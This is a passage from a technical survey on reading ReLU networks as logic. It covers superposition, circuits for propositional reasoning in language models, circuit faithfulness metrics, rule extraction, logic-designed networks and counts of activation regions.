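One of Geiger and colleagues' examples, a network close to network A, computes the larger of two positive numbers x₁ and x₂. Its output is half the sum of three hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). To simplify the network, they remove the third unit and let the output depend directly on x₁ and x₂. They also merge the other two units into one variable and reduce it to two values, depending on whether x₁ is at least x₂. This leaves a single rule, which outputs x₁ if x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ otherwise.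 Symbolic execution would lead to essentially the same rule, as a decision structure with one half-space test.

They present the rule as an abstraction of the network, but it fails an interchange intervention. On the input (5, 4), the network outputs 5. If we replace the values of the two difference units with those from (3, 1), which are 2 and 0, the network outputs (2 + 0 + 9)/2 = 5.5. The rule still predicts 5, because x₁ is larger in both inputs. The half-space test is correct for every input, but it keeps only the sign of the difference, while the network also passes on its size. A decision structure can therefore match all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about its intermediate steps.

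Another example is an explicitly logical task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes in each pair, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which two groups of four units hold these intermediate results, and every aligned intervention gave the output that the algorithm predicts. In a trained network, inspecting the weights did not reveal whether the algorithm was there. It appeared only after distributed alignment search found a rotation of the hidden activations that matched each variable to directions instead of individual units. The search has to be limited to fairly simple mappings such as rotations, because arbitrary ones can make almost any algorithm fit.

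### Computing ANDs with shared units

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. Directions matter because a network can represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) explains that these directions are nearly but not exactly at right angles, so each feature slightly interferes with the others. Superposition also makes units polysemantic, meaning that one unit helps represent several features. "This unit is on" may therefore have no simple meaning, even though it is an elementary proposition in the network's formal logic.

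Networks can also compute logical operations in superposition. Suppose there are m true-or-false inputs and we want the AND of every pair. The direct method uses one unit per pair, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), which is the Łukasiewicz conjunction xᵢ ⊙ xⱼ. This takes m(m − 1)/2 units. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a more economical method for sparse inputs, meaning that only a few are true at once:

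- Each unit receives a random subset of the inputs and responds if at least two of them are true.
- To read off the AND of xᵢ and xⱼ, we average all the units whose subsets contain both.

If xᵢ and xⱼ are both true, all of these units respond. Otherwise, some may still respond because of other inputs, but most will not when few inputs are true, so the average is close to the correct answer. With well-chosen subsets, the number of units grows only like m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Making m a thousand times larger multiplies the number of pairs by about a million, but m^(2/3) by only 100.

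This construction shows what a network could do, but training may produce something different. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network trained to compute all pairwise ANDs. The network learned a dense circuit, whereas the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, and it used this circuit only when the inputs were sparse enough.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that finding an AND in a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. In network A, for example, the activation pattern determines the truth value of every element of the algebra, including those the network doesn't use in its computation.

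### Recovering a formula from trained weights

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for ANDs of this kind in trained ReLU networks. Their approach, combinatorial interpretability, relies mainly on whether each weight is positive, negative or close to zero, and does not require running the network. They hypothesize that a network computes an AND by giving its inputs the same code, which is a set of units to which each of those inputs has positive weights. Each unit in the code computes ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), where b is a learned threshold.

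In Adler and colleagues' main example, a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden units learned an OR of eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. The training data were 30,000 random inputs with two to six true variables each. The raw weight matrix showed no obvious pattern. The researchers then placed the columns of paired inputs side by side and kept only the units with positive output weights. Within each pair, the columns were now almost identical. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ shared a code made up of units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15.

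The codes overlapped. Unit 4 belonged to the codes of four ANDs, so its activation alone could not show which of them was true. The inputs x₃ and x₄, which do not form an AND in the formula, shared units 0 and 4. When only these two inputs were true, they produced a weak signal for "yes", and unit 3, which had a negative output weight, cancelled it. The weights from x₃ and x₁₁ into unit 3 had opposite signs, so this unit had much less effect when those were the two true inputs.

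A simple procedure recovered the formula from the first-layer weights. For each input, it takes the absolute values of that input's column of weights, finds the other column that correlates with it most strongly, and assumes that the two inputs form an AND. Across networks of different sizes, the procedure almost always recovered the whole formula if the network had been trained on enough data to do well on new inputs.

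The recovered formula has eight ANDs and is far shorter than an exact translation. Pan and Srikumar's theorem would turn the same network into an OR of ANDs with up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 half-space tests. The shorter formula leaves out how strongly the network responds and what it does on inputs unlike its training data, such as those with ten true variables. The procedure also depends on knowing that the formula is an OR of two-variable ANDs. Adler and colleagues found similar codes for other kinds of formulas, but mostly in networks with a single hidden layer.

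Adler and colleagues also found a limit to this kind of coding. With four variables in each AND, networks began to make training errors when the number of ANDs reached the number of hidden units. The researchers think that there was no longer room for enough codes without too much overlap, and that the networks had no other method to use.

### Propositional reasoning in language models

Language models are much larger and use a different architecture, the transformer. They process text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and small feedforward networks, called MLP blocks, process each token separately.

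In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave three language models problems with two rules, such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts, such as "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true". The models had to find the truth value of either C or E and write a short proof before the answer. The first token of the proof was the letter of a relevant fact. To get this token right when the problem is about C, a model has to find the rule about C, look up whether A and B are true, and choose A.

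The most detailed analysis concerns Gemma-2-9B, which solved about 83% of the problems with "or". Hong and colleagues changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first token from A to D, and used patching to find the heads responsible for the change. They identified four families:

- Rule-locating heads connect the variable in the question to the rule that ends in it. The main example placed more than 85% of its attention there.
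- Mover heads carry information about the question and the rule to the position where the answer begins.
- Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant fact.
- Decision heads attend to the letter that the model should write.

They tested these roles separately. For instance, swapping the order of the two rules leaves the answer unchanged but should affect any head that looks up a rule by its position in the text. When they patched in activations from the swapped prompt, the rule-locating heads showed the largest effects.

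The circuit has 13 heads in total. To test it, Hong and colleagues let only these heads run normally and gave all the others their activations from the prompt with the other question. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the two possible first tokens, as a share of the difference in the intact model:

| Heads running normally | Share of the original difference |
|---|---|
| all 13 | 0.94 |
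| all except the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| all except the mover heads | −0.40 |
| all except the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| all except the decision heads | −1.11 |
| none | −1.00 |

A negative number means that the model favored the other question's answer. The results are strong evidence that the 13 heads form a chain from the question to the answer, but they do not rule out contributions from other heads. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes about a similar method, when some components duplicate the work of others, a small set can pass a sufficiency test while leaving out real contributors.

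The circuit mostly explains how the model finds the relevant information, and explains less of how it evaluates "or". Hong and colleagues found some evidence on this in the larger Gemma-2-27B, which they tested on problems with both "and" and "or". Some of its heads attend to these two words and strongly affect the output when one word replaces the other. For comparison, they also trained small three-layer transformers on the task. These were almost perfectly accurate, but their steps were much harder to separate. A network can therefore solve logic problems reliably without a distinct part for each step.

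*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied four models on 11 logical rules, including De Morgan's laws. A typical prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for C. Ablating the facts had its main effect in early layers, ablating the definition in middle layers, and ablating the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the definition came before the facts, so it does not simply follow the order of the text.

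They also identified heads that attend to the truth values in the prompt. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 of these heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while ablating 64 heads without an assigned role increased it by 0.04. The results were less clear in the other model families. In Mistral-7B, ablating heads without a role also did considerable damage, and in Llama-3.1-8B the different types of heads were hard to tell apart.

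The analysis included only pairs of prompts in which the model answered both versions correctly, which for Llama and Mistral was between 35% and 40% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they know when the MLP blocks matter but not what they compute. Those blocks may be where two truth values are combined into a third. If so, these studies have traced how facts move through the model but have not found the logical operation.

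Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer deductions in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. Their models had to choose known facts, apply a rule, add the conclusion to the facts and repeat. Removing about 3% of the attention heads, selected by patching, reduced the accuracy of the reasoning steps on artificial problems to almost zero in every model, while removing as many heads at random did far less harm. Removing the selected heads also hurt performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, substantially more than random removal did, so the heads needed for deduction are not a separate logic module.

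### How much of the behaviour a circuit covers

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it works alone and how much the network loses without it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use formulas for both. Let m(C) be the average score on a task when only the circuit C runs normally and everything else has its mean value. Let m(M) be the score of the whole model, m(∅) the score with everything ablated, and m(C̄) the score with only the circuit ablated. Then

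$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and a completeness of 0 because removing it leaves nothing useful. These scores are unnecessary for an exact translation, which by definition computes the same function as the network.

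*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), one of the fullest circuit accounts so far, shows how far real circuits can be from this ideal. It examines how language models learn from examples in a prompt to label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In this account, some attention heads store the type of each example sentence at its label, and others later find the labels whose stored type matches the new sentence. Gao and Gao tested the steps by patching between prompts that differed in only one place, and found the same overall mechanism in three models.

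Gao and Gao measured the margin by which Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, preferred the correct label. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60% of this margin when they replaced the output of the other heads at the final position. A larger circuit of 189 heads produced more than twice the intact model's margin, because many of the heads outside it reduce the preference for the correct label. Gao and Gao take this as evidence that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates. The result shows that the 189 heads are sufficient for the task, but the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour, because it more than doubles the margin. No single matching head was necessary, so the account describes groups of heads that work together.

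The results also depended on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text, their circuit kept none of the margin and did no better than random heads. It outperformed random heads only when the averages came from similar prompts with the same two labels. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, earlier researchers had concluded that faithfulness scores reflect the choice of method as much as the circuit.

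In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including Boolean logic, in five models. Circuits built from whole attention heads and MLP blocks contained mostly the same components from one example to the next, but removing a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across examples. For Boolean logic, removing the recurring components did little more harm than removing random ones.

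Li and Subramani also used two automated methods for finding circuits and measured the overlap between circuits as the number of shared components divided by the total number of distinct components in the two. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23. One of the methods found circuits for two different tasks that overlapped more, at 0.56. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) cites other evidence that several distinct circuits can produce the same behaviour, so finding one that works does not rule out others.

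These problems arise even though, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) observes, most detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. They are also hard to fix with more testing. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes completeness as computationally intractable to check, and notes that a circuit can match the model on one input while computing a very different function elsewhere. Subtracting one small network's decision structure from another's can rule out such hidden disagreement, but circuit researchers have no comparable guarantee for the models they study.

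## The neuro-symbolic view: rules extracted from networks or built into them

Circuit researchers accept an incomplete account of a network if it follows the network's steps. Neuro-symbolic researchers, who combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic, want rules short enough for a person to check, such as a doctor reviewing a diagnosis. In their view, someone has to extract these rules from a trained network, usually losing some accuracy, or design the network so that people can read its weights as logic.

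### Rules from weights and rules from behaviour

Decompositional extraction builds rules from a network's weights and units. Pedagogical extraction treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its inputs and outputs. Some methods combine the two.

The field dates from the late 1980s, when Gallant proposed expert systems made of threshold units that stood for conjunctions, as *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) recounts. A few years later, Towell and Shavlik extracted M-of-N rules, which state that a unit is on if at least M of N conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{X₁, X₂, ¬X₃} holds if at least two of "X₁", "X₂" and "not X₃" are true. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, point out that every such rule is itself a simple threshold unit. If true counts as 1 and false as 0, the example becomes

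$$x_1 + x_2 + (1 - x_3) \ge 2,$$

which is a half-space condition with weights of 1 and −1. Extracting an M-of-N rule from a unit therefore means giving its important inputs equal weight and ignoring the rest.

The classic pedagogical method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995. It queries the network and grows a decision tree from the outputs, as *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes. Later decompositional methods work on deep networks. DeepRED, for example, extracts intermediate rules layer by layer.

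Researchers judge extracted rules by their accuracy (how often they give the right answer), their fidelity (how often they give the network's answer) and their size. For a network f, rules g and N test inputs, the usual formula is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs } x \text{ with } f(x) = g(x)}{N}.$$

Network A shows how much fidelity depends on the test inputs. Suppose we want rules for when its output is positive, and each condition in a rule may involve only x or only y. Such rules can't match the diagonal boundaries exactly. A good short approximation answers "yes" if x > 2/3 and y < 1/3, or if x < 1/3 and y > 2/3. Its fidelity over the whole square is about 92%, but a rule that always answers "no" already scores 75%, because the output is positive on only a quarter of the square. On the four corners alone, the approximation scores 100% and the rule that always answers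 "no" scores 50%.

The exact translations in the previous sections, including TADS and Zhang and Bölcskei's formulas, are decompositional extraction with perfect fidelity and no limit on the size of the result. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* claims that older methods leave an "irreducible fidelity gap" because they approximate a trained network. The exact translations show that this claim is too strong if it applies to all extraction after training. The gap comes from requiring short rules of a particular form.

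A rule can also be short and certain if it covers only some inputs. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a statement φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that whenever the input x satisfies φ, the network's output N(x) satisfies ψ. In network A, for example, the rule "if x and y are both below 0.5, the output is 0" holds for every input. A fidelity of 99% on test inputs can't establish that any rule holds for every input.

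### What extraction costs

*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) compares five networks of different designs on one classification task. The networks were right between 95.1% and 96.3% of the time, and the rules extracted from them between 92.6% and 94%. A decision tree trained directly on the data reached only 84.4%, so even someone who only wanted rules would have done better here by training a network first.

A July workshop on logical methods for neural networks at FLOC (2026), a logic conference, had a session called "From Neural Networks to Logic". One paper, on fuzzy logic formulas, covered exact translation, and another, *From MLPs to Logic* by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, covered approximate extraction. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie trained ordinary networks on two medical datasets and fitted a decision tree to each network's answers. They turned the tree's paths into rules, then built a second network that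 could only apply those rules. To reduce the number of rules, they calculated Shapley values for the rules instead of the inputs and kept the most influential ones.

| Dataset | Original network | All extracted rules | Selected rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 94% | 89% with 14 rules | 92% with 4 rules |
| diabetes | 77% | 72% with 31 rules | 73% with 8 rules |

The shorter lists did better because some rules conflicted with others. In the breast cancer data, removing one rule for benign tumours cut accuracy to 36%, while removing three harmful rules together raised it from 89% to 92%.

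All these percentages measure accuracy. Dropping a rule that leads to wrong diagnoses makes the list more useful to a doctor, but it also makes the list less faithful to the network if the network makes the same mistakes. Alsowail and colleagues acknowledge that their rules do not represent the original network exactly. Only the later step, which converts the tree into rules, is exact.

### Which layers have short rules

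Odense and d'Avila Garcez examined deep networks one layer at a time to see which parts short rules could describe. They took each layer's inputs from the network itself, so errors from earlier layers could not build up. For each unit they studied, the search had three steps:

1. Choose a threshold for the unit that best separates the network's final answers, so that "above the threshold" becomes a true-or-false statement.
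2. Choose thresholds for the unit's inputs that best predict this statement, and negate the inputs with negative weights.
3. Sort the inputs by the size of their weights and, for every N, try all M-of-N rules on the N inputs with the largest weights.

The error E of a rule is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. Its complexity C depends on its length when written as an OR of ANDs. An M-of-N rule then contains

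$$M\binom{N}{M}$$

conditions, counting repetitions. A 2-of-3 rule, for instance, is an OR of three pairs and has six. Odense and d'Avila Garcez take the logarithm of this number and divide it by the logarithm of the largest possible length, which gives a complexity between 0 and 1. The search picks the rule with the lowest value of E + βC, so a larger β favours shorter rules.

Short rules closely matched the output layer of several image classifiers. For a network trained on MNIST, rules with an average complexity of 0.7 agreed with the output layer 99.6% of the time. Setting β to 0.1 reduced complexity to 0.06 but agreement only to 98.7%. Results for Fashion-MNIST were similar, and on a dataset of faces the rules reached 99.9% agreement at a complexity of 0.024. Relatively few of the units feeding the output layer seem to matter for any one class.

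The hidden layers were much harder to describe with rules. For many of their units, even the most complex M-of-N rules left a sizeable error. The worst was a layer of 128 units just before the output, where many inputs hardly mattered individually but together had a significant effect. Describing ReLU networks took more complex rules than describing networks with the S-shaped tanh activation. When the earlier layers had learned to compress and reconstruct images instead of classifying them, no rule of any complexity described even the output layer accurately.

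Odense and d'Avila Garcez conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's "internal logic", the same phrase that Villani and McBurney use for something every ReLU network has. The two claims are compatible because the weights and bias of a hidden ReLU unit always give an exact condition in terms of the previous layer, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez show that replacing those weights with equal ones, and the inputs with true-or-false values, often loses too much.

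In network A, the rule 1-of-{h1 > 0.5, h2 > 0.5} describes h3 exactly, because h1 and h2 are never both positive. But no M-of-N rule with one threshold for x and one for y describes h1, because its boundary is diagonal.

Even accurate rules can classify inputs differently from the layer they describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 images so that the MNIST network misclassified all of them. When they replaced its output layer with M-of-N rules, the network classified 376 of the images correctly. This difference may improve robustness.

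### When a network encodes a body of knowledge

One can also start with a body of knowledge L and ask whether a given network N encodes it. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives a general definition based on an encoding function, which assigns a set of interpretations (valuations, in propositional logic) to each state of the network. We let the network run until it settles into a stable state or a repeating cycle. We then combine the sets of interpretations for all the states it can end up in, usually by taking their union or intersection, to get M_N.

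- The network is a neural model of L if M_N is not empty and L is true in all its interpretations.
- It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, every statement that is true throughout M_N follows from L.

In one example, L is the statement that A and B are both true or both false. The network has two units, one for A and one for B, and its weights make it alternate between "both off" and "both on" from any starting point. These two states correspond to the two ways of making L true, so the network is a semantic encoding of L.

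Network A's theory has the axioms ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂) and p₃ → (p₁ ∨ p₂). To apply the definition, we hold each input fixed, let the network settle, and count p₁, p₂ and p₃ as true if h1, h2 and h3, respectively, are on. Across all inputs, five patterns occur, and they are exactly the five valuations that satisfy the axioms. Network A is therefore a semantic encoding of its theory. If the theory had only the axiom ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂), the network would still be a neural model of it but not a semantic encoding, because 001 satisfies that axiom but never occurs.

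This success was guaranteed, because we obtained the axioms by denying the patterns that never occur. Every ReLU network encodes its own theory in the same way. A network can fail to meet the definition when the knowledge comes from elsewhere. For example, Network A is not even a neural model of p₃ → p₁, because the pattern 011 occurs.

Applying the definition in this way also means treating the hidden units as visible and the inputs as hidden, which reverses their usual roles. The framework assigns symbolic meaning only to a network's visible units, typically its inputs and outputs, on the assumption that hidden units have none of their own. The most common kind of encoding function then gives each visible unit one elementary proposition. This suits variables that mean "this unit is on", but not the alternative theory with a variable for each half-space condition, because network A has four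 such conditions and only three hidden units.

The choice of encoding function matters because, if any function is allowed, a network with a single stable state can encode any body of knowledge. We can simply assign all the right interpretations to that one state. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every automaton under a suitable mapping. They expect the mapping to preserve some structure but leave open which structure. Reading "on" as "true" is at least not arbitrary, since a ReLU unit passes a signal only when it is on.

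### Compiling logic into networks

According to Odense and d'Avila Garcez, McCulloch and Pitts already aimed to connect their model neurons with logical operations in the paper that introduced the neurons. In the 1990s, Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks (KBANN) made it practical to turn logic into networks. KBANN builds existing rules into a network, trains the network on data, and extracts a revised set of rules.

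*Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) describes a general way to turn a circuit into a ReLU network. A circuit here is a diagram of elementary operations, or gates, that together compute a function. (In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is instead something researchers find inside a trained network.) The construction replaces each gate, whether logical or arithmetic, with a small ReLU network that performs the same operation. The resulting network has roughly as many units as the circuit has gates, connected in roughly the same way. On a digital computer, where numbers have limited precision, it reproduces the circuit's results exactly.

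This approach produces nearly the same network as network A when applied to the textbook formula for XOR, "x and not y, or y and not x". The ReLU units for the Łukasiewicz connectives turn the two "and" parts into h1 and h2, as before. The "or" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2), which, for inputs of 0 and 1, is 1 when XOR is true and 0 otherwise. Network A instead ends with ReLU(h1 + h2 − 0.5), which is positive at the same two corners, (0, 1) and (1, 0).

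Kratsios and colleagues conclude that neural networks can perform any reasoning task, given unlimited perfect data and idealised training. In their proof, they construct the weights directly, while ordinary training adjusts them gradually to reduce errors on a limited set of examples. Training may therefore end with different weights that fit the examples equally well, or fail to find a good fit at all. The experiments of Schlüter and colleagues and of Pan and Srikumar showed that a network can be large enough to represent a solution and still fail to learn it.

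The steps of a compiled network are readable because of how the network was built. KBANN starts training from a readable network, but training can still move the weights away from the original rules.

### Networks designed to be read

Logic Explained Networks, or LENs, are networks whose inputs are already meaningful concepts. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, convert the inputs and outputs to true-or-false values after training, tabulate which combinations lead to which answer, and simplify the table into a formula. To keep the formula short, they prune the network in one of three ways:

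- The ψ network keeps only a few connections into each unit, so that every unit has its own small rule.
- The μ network removes unimportant inputs but leaves the rest of the network free.
- The ReLU network stays intact. For each example, the method computes the affine formula of its activation region and keeps the concepts with the largest weights.

One test was to predict whether intensive-care patients would survive, using 90 medical features. Ciravegna and colleagues compared the three designs with a decision tree of at most five levels, measuring the size of each explanation by the number of terms in its formula:

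| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity of the explanation | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ψ network | 77.2% | 51.6% | 20.6 |
| μ network | 80.0% | 88.4% | 15.8 |
| ReLU network | 80.1% | 75.6% | 39.5 |
| decision tree | 77.5% | 100% | 66.6 |

Of the three LENs, the ReLU network is the closest to the exact translations. It was slightly more accurate than the others, but its formulas were the longest. Ciravegna and colleagues rate its interpretability as low because its explanations come from single examples and can differ greatly even within a class.

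The fidelity gap remains because the logic comes from a table made after training. Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, avoid this with a layer called TELL, whose weights cannot be negative. If the inputs are 0 or 1, turning an input on can then never change the answer from "yes" to "no". The layer's rule is therefore a list of the smallest groups of inputs whose weights add up to more than −b, where b is the bias. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) gives an example with weights 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5. The first input is enough by itself, and so are the other two together, which gives

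$$x_1 \vee (x_2 \wedge x_3).$$

The layer also receives 1 − x for each input x, so that it can express "not". An extra step learns thresholds for inputs that are not 0 or 1. The rule for a single output is exact when the inputs are binary, but finding it can take exponential time.

Ragno and colleagues tested whether different models would reveal a rule that they had planted in artificial data:

$$(x_1 > 0.5 \wedge x_2 > 0.2) \vee (x_1 > 0.5 \wedge x_3 > 0.7).$$

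TELL was right 96.8% of the time, and its best run gave almost exactly this rule, with thresholds of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. The ReLU version of the LEN was right 99.1% of the time, but the rule extracted from its best run was just x₁ > 0.5. This rule is wrong only when x₁ is above 0.5, x₂ is at most 0.2 and x₃ is at most 0.7, which happens for 7% of inputs. Its fidelity score was therefore still about 93%, even though it left out two of the three relevant inputs. (Ragno and colleagues calculate fidelity as an F1-score, which combines false alarms and misses, instead of as a simple percentage of agreement.)

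TELL and LENs let people read the logic that joins concepts to classes, but the concepts may still come from an ordinary network. In one of Ciravegna and colleagues' experiments, the μ network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was even, and its formula was "not 1, not 3, not 5, not 7 and not 9". This is correct and easy to read, but a convolutional network had already done the harder task of recognising the digit. In *LogicCBMs* (2025), the model learns the logic between concepts and classes during training. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpinan instead combine convolutional networks with decision trees (*Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*).

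Differentiable logic gate networks use logic from input to output. Each unit has two inputs and learns which of the 16 possible two-input gates to apply, such as AND or XOR. As *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) explains, training requires smooth functions, so a₁ AND a₂ becomes the product a₁ · a₂, and each unit learns a probability for every gate. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate. This can reduce accuracy, which fell from 90.7% to 87.5% in one baseline network in *From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025).

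The finished network is a Boolean formula, but not necessarily a readable one. *LILogic Net* (2025) reports networks of 8,000 gates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Learning which gates to connect raised their accuracy from about 44% to 52%. The inputs of such networks are not named concepts either. A larger design in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* (2026) compares each of a pixel's three colour values with 31 thresholds, which turns every pixel into 93 true-or-false inputs. People can read a LEN's formulas because they are short and use familiar concepts, but a network built from logic gates need not have either property.

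### Whether designed-in logic explains the right model

However, the rules of a network designed to be readable may not explain how an existing network reaches its answers. TELL's ban on negative weights and the pruning in LENs exclude many solutions that ordinary training could find, so a readable network may reach the same answers in a different way.

Defenders of readable models can reply that the existing network can often be replaced. Ciravegna and colleagues argue that interpretable models are, in principle, best suited to supporting human decisions. If a hospital uses a readable model instead of a black box, the rules describe the model that makes the predictions. Nolte and colleagues justified analysing a reduced network in the same way.

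The reply works best when the readable model is about as accurate as its alternative. In Ragno and colleagues' test on photographs of 200 bird species, TELL and the ReLU version of the LEN each had an accuracy of about 92.4%. In another test on birds, the inputs were similarities to typical image patches that an existing network had learned. That network's accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 82.3% for TELL.

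It does not help someone who needs to understand a network already in use. Researchers can train a readable model to imitate that network, as Ciravegna and colleagues did with a separate classifier for the intensive-care data. The μ network's rules agreed with 88% of the classifier's predictions. Ragno et al., in *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, use TELL to model the decision function of a graph neural network, which processes data made up of connected points. They report that their explanations follow the network's decision process more closely than those from earlier methods. They call the result a logic-based approximation, so its fidelity to the original network still has to be measured.

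## How large an exact logical description becomes

Several exact translations can grow exponentially with the size of the network, whereas extracted rules are short because they leave out some of what the network does. A translation too large to write down would be of little use, even if it provably exists. The size of an exact translation depends on how many activation regions the network has and whether the description has to list them.

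### Regions in a single layer

With one hidden layer, every boundary is a hyperplane, and counting the regions is a classical problem in geometry. For example, ten units with two inputs give ten lines in a plane. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point, each new line crosses all the earlier ones. These crossings cut the new line into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The first line creates two regions, the second adds two, the third adds three, and so on up to ten, for a total of 56. Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable patterns, so only about one in eighteen occurs.

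For n units and d inputs, the same reasoning gives

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{n}{j}$$

regions when the hyperplanes are in general position, meaning that none of them are parallel or meet in special ways. Hanin and Rolnick point out that this is roughly nᵈ/d! when n is much larger than d, and 2ⁿ when there are no more units than inputs. An MNIST network has 784 inputs, so a first layer of 100 units in general position produces all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns somewhere in the input space, though not necessarily on inputs with valid pixel values. This agrees with Schlüter's tests, in which the first layer had infeasible paths only when it had more units than inputs.

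### What depth adds

In network A, h1 + h2 equals |x − y|, which in effect folds the square along its diagonal. The unit h3 then adds one boundary to the folded square, which becomes two boundaries when the square is unfolded. Further layers can fold the square again. The sawtooth function from Zhang and Bölcskei's work on many-valued logic repeatedly folds the range of a single input, and its number of pieces doubles with each fold.

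Montúfar and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, proved how far this can go. With d inputs and L layers of n units each, where n is at least d, some choice of weights gives a number of linear regions that grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{n}{d}\right)^{(L-1)d} n^d.$$

With two inputs and ten units per layer, each additional layer multiplies this expression by 25. A single layer of 50 units with the same two inputs gives at most 1,276 regions.

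These are the most favourable weights, however, and networks in practice come nowhere near this growth. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for random weights and biases, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!}$$

in a large enough cube, where N is the total number of units and is at least d. The constant T depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. To create many regions, a typical unit has to switch on and off over and over as the input changes, which takes either very steep slopes or finely coordinated weights. Random weights are unlikely to have these properties, and gradient-based training seems to have trouble finding them.

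Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions during training, on two-dimensional slices through the input space of MNIST networks. For a network with N units, the count started near N²/2 (1,800 for 60 units) and changed little afterwards. It stayed low even when they trained networks to memorise random labels, where more regions should help.

Counting whole regions exactly is possible for small networks. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, start from the pattern of any input and use linear programming to find which units' boundaries enclose its region. Crossing each boundary leads to a neighbouring region, and they repeat this step from each new region until they find no more. They applied this method to networks trained to separate three clusters of random points. The table gives their average counts for networks with five inputs and 16 units per layer,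 next to the formula's count for the same number of units in a single layer.

| Hidden layers | Units | Regions found | Same units in one layer | Conceivable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 32 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 4.3 billion |
| 3 | 48 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 281 trillion |
| 4 | 64 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Depth made little difference here, and the deepest networks had fewer regions than a single layer would have. Still, five million regions is a lot for a network with 64 units and five inputs. Gaines and Bi could not complete the search on two 128-unit networks, one with eight inputs and one with ten, and stopped at eight million regions.

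The title of Hanin and Rolnick's paper describes the patterns as "surprisingly few", which is true compared with the maximum. However, the input dimension is still an exponent in their bound, and restricting the count to a two-dimensional slice removes that source of growth. Their 60-unit networks may have 1,800 regions on a slice, but if the first layer has 20 units in general position, that layer alone creates 2²⁰ regions, about a million, in the full 784-dimensional input space.

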